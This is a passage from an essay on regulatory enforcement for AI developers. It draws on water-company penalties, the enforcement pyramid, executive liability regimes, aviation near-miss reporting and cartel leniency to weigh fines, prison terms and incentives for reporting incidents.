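In response to sewage spills, the UK Parliament passed the *Water (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025), which lowers the standard of proof for civil penalties on water companies and introduces automatic penalties for some offences. Penalties can now reach £500,000, according to Gordons LLP's *Faster penalties as part of water system overhaul* (2026), though in July 2026 the law firm still described the lower standard of proof as coming soon. The Environment Agency's *Regulating the water industry* (2025) says the agency will use faster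 civil penalties for lesser offences and concentrate prosecutions on the most serious.

The same Act added prison sentences for obstructing an investigation, not for the pollution itself. According to Full Fact's *Has the government introduced new criminal sanctions against water companies*, executives face up to two years if the obstruction happens with their consent or through their neglect. The UK government's *Polluting water bosses face up to two years in prison* justifies the penalty by saying that some companies had failed to hand over vital evidence about illegal spills. No water executive had gone to prison since the industry was privatized.

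Britain now has a system much like the one the American paper mills faced, with civil penalties for most violations and prison for people who hide them. It is too early to know whether it works.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of how mild and harsh penalties fit together in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, regulators persuade and advise. If a company doesn't respond, regulators move up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, then prosecution, and finally the suspension or loss of its licence. They move back down when the company cooperates.

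According to figures Macrory collected, British regulators carried out at least 2.8 million inspections and sent 400,000 warning letters in a year, but brought only about 25,000 prosecutions. Most of the regulators had few penalties they could use between a letter or notice and criminal prosecution.

In this theory, mild measures work because the regulator can escalate to harsher ones, so a low maximum penalty weakens every milder measure. Suppose a regulator writes to a developer about a problem that would cost $5 million to fix. Ignoring the letter carries no penalty in itself, but if it leads to a 50% chance of a $20 million fine, the expected cost is $10 million, so the developer fixes the problem. If the fine can't exceed $1 million, the expected cost at the same odds is at most $500,000, and the developer saves money by ignoring the letter and risking the fine.

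The paper mill results seem to contradict this theory, because formal orders had no detectable effect even though regulators could impose fines. But while 18 of the 23 authorities issued such orders over the two pollutants, only eight ever fined a mill over them, so in many states a mill had no reason to see an order as a step towards a fine. That would reconcile the results with the theory, but nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

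The pyramid also has a practical weakness, because a regulator that always starts at the bottom lets every company's first violation go unpunished. This matters little for a late document, but if a developer has lost control of a dangerous model, there may not be time for a letter, a fine and a trial. Regulators need to be able to start near the top in such cases, as the Secretary of Commerce could with an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 gives California no such option. The EU can demand a model's withdrawal, which may frighten a company more than prosecution would.

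### Holding executives responsible

Since 2003, individuals in Britain who take part in a cartel have faced criminal prosecution and up to five years in prison. Three men went to prison in 2008 for fixing the price of marine hose, but they had already made a plea agreement in the United States. A case against British Airways executives collapsed in 2010, and a jury acquitted two directors of companies that made steel tanks in 2015. Prosecutors originally had to prove dishonesty, but Parliament dropped that requirement for later conduct because it made convictions so difficult. The penalty is severe, but it probably deters few people because courts so rarely impose it.

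The other approach is the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The statements address the problem Florida's prosecutors now face of working out who was in charge of what at OpenAI.

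The sanctions so far have been civil and fairly rare. In 2018 regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer about £82,000 over a failed computer migration. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is a separate crime that carries up to seven years in prison, but nobody appears to have been tried for it. In a survey by the regulator, most firms said the regime had improved behaviour, although banks have good reason to tell their own supervisor that. No study has isolated the regime's effect on misconduct.

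A 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues found that, in some studies of individuals, more punishment was associated with more financial offending, while punishing companies was associated with less. These results come from few studies, and the research on individuals often relied on self-reports. Still, the case for threatening executives depends more on theory and surveys of managers than on proof that such threats reduce offending.

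For AI, written responsibilities may be the more useful part of the British model. If a law required each developer to name the person responsible for incident reports, a regulator could fine that person or, in cases of deliberate concealment, help prosecutors charge them. Without a named person, courts might never send anyone to prison.

### Would criminal penalties make companies hide incidents?

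Companies often argue that they will stop reporting problems if reports can be used to prosecute them. Arlen's model of internal checks supports this concern, but the effect on reporting depends on whether the law punishes companies for the incident or for failing to report it.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company an amount *R* in penalties and lost business. If the company hides it, there is a chance *q* that someone finds out, and the company then loses *R* plus a further penalty *H* for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper when *R* is less than *q*(*R* + *H*), or in other words when:

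*H* > *R*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If reporting costs $20 million and there is a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding has to exceed $180 million to make reporting less expensive. That threshold drops to $20 million if audits raise the chance of discovery to 50%. If the chance stays at 10% but a promise of leniency reduces the cost of reporting to $2 million, the threshold is $18 million. Even with a 50% chance of discovery, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is enough only when reporting costs less than $1 million.

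Making the incident itself a crime raises *R* and gives companies more reason to hide it, while making concealment a crime raises *H* and gives them less. Concealment was a crime for the paper mills, and almost half of them reported at least one of their own violations. However, inspectors could sample the water, so a mill that lied risked getting caught.

US aviation offers pilots some protection from penalties to encourage honest reporting. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US aviation regulator soon set up a confidential reporting scheme, but pilots distrusted it because the regulator could also punish them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over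 the scheme in 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

A 2001 Danish law made it an offence for air traffic controllers not to report an incident, but protected those who did report from punishment in most cases. The country's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The rise is far too large to be explained by more dangerous flying. Because the law changed confidentiality, immunity and the duty to report at the same time, nobody can tell which change mattered most.

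The UK government's *Ethical business regulation* similarly argues that, across business in general, regulators will hear about the most problems in a "no blame culture". It also accepts that people who set out to break the law deserve proportionate punishment. The two ideas are compatible if regulators can tell honest mistakes from deliberate violations, which is often difficult.

Companies confess to joining cartels despite the threat of prison, but they do so in exchange for immunity. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee immunity to the first cartel member that came forward before an investigation, along with its cooperating employees. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the policy had made cartels 62% more likely to be detected and had cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59%. He inferred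 this from the cartels that prosecutors discovered, since nobody can count the hidden ones.

The threat of prison probably makes immunity more valuable, but it isn't essential, since the European Commission also receives many confessions even though it can fine only companies. Both systems create a race to confess, because each member of a cartel knows that another may confess first. A developer that loses control of a model has no such partners, but its employees, and sometimes a victim like Hugging Face, could tell the authorities. An offer of leniency to the company would work better if it expired as soon as one of them reported the incident.

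Criminal penalties would probably keep AI companies from reporting incidents if the law made every serious incident a crime, but probably not if it punished only deliberate concealment. The FRONTIER Act's own prison term applies only to people who defy emergency orders, so the act would add little to the risk of reporting an ordinary incident, but it also would not add a prison term for hiding one.

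### Frequent violations and rare disasters

A paper mill can exceed its pollution limits every month and a factory can record injuries every week, so researchers could see the effect of a fine or an inspection within a year or two. AI safety laws are meant to prevent disasters that may happen once or never. If five developers each had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe and a law halved that chance, the expected rate would fall from one catastrophe every 20 years to one every 40. No study could detect even this large improvement in time to be useful.

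*In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016), a reply to the follow-up review, argued that researchers should care less about how many violations companies commit than about how much harm enforcement prevents. Braithwaite's example was financial regulation, where stopping a global crisis matters more than reducing the number of fraudulent mortgages. Although the evidence from mills and factories is a good guide to whether fines will get AI developers to file their safety documents, it is a poor guide to whether the filing will prevent deaths.

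Data on near misses could partly fill the gap, as it does in aviation. A regulator could count how often developers lose control of models in testing and see whether the number changes after the first fine. But a rise might mean only that companies were reporting more honestly, as it did in Denmark.
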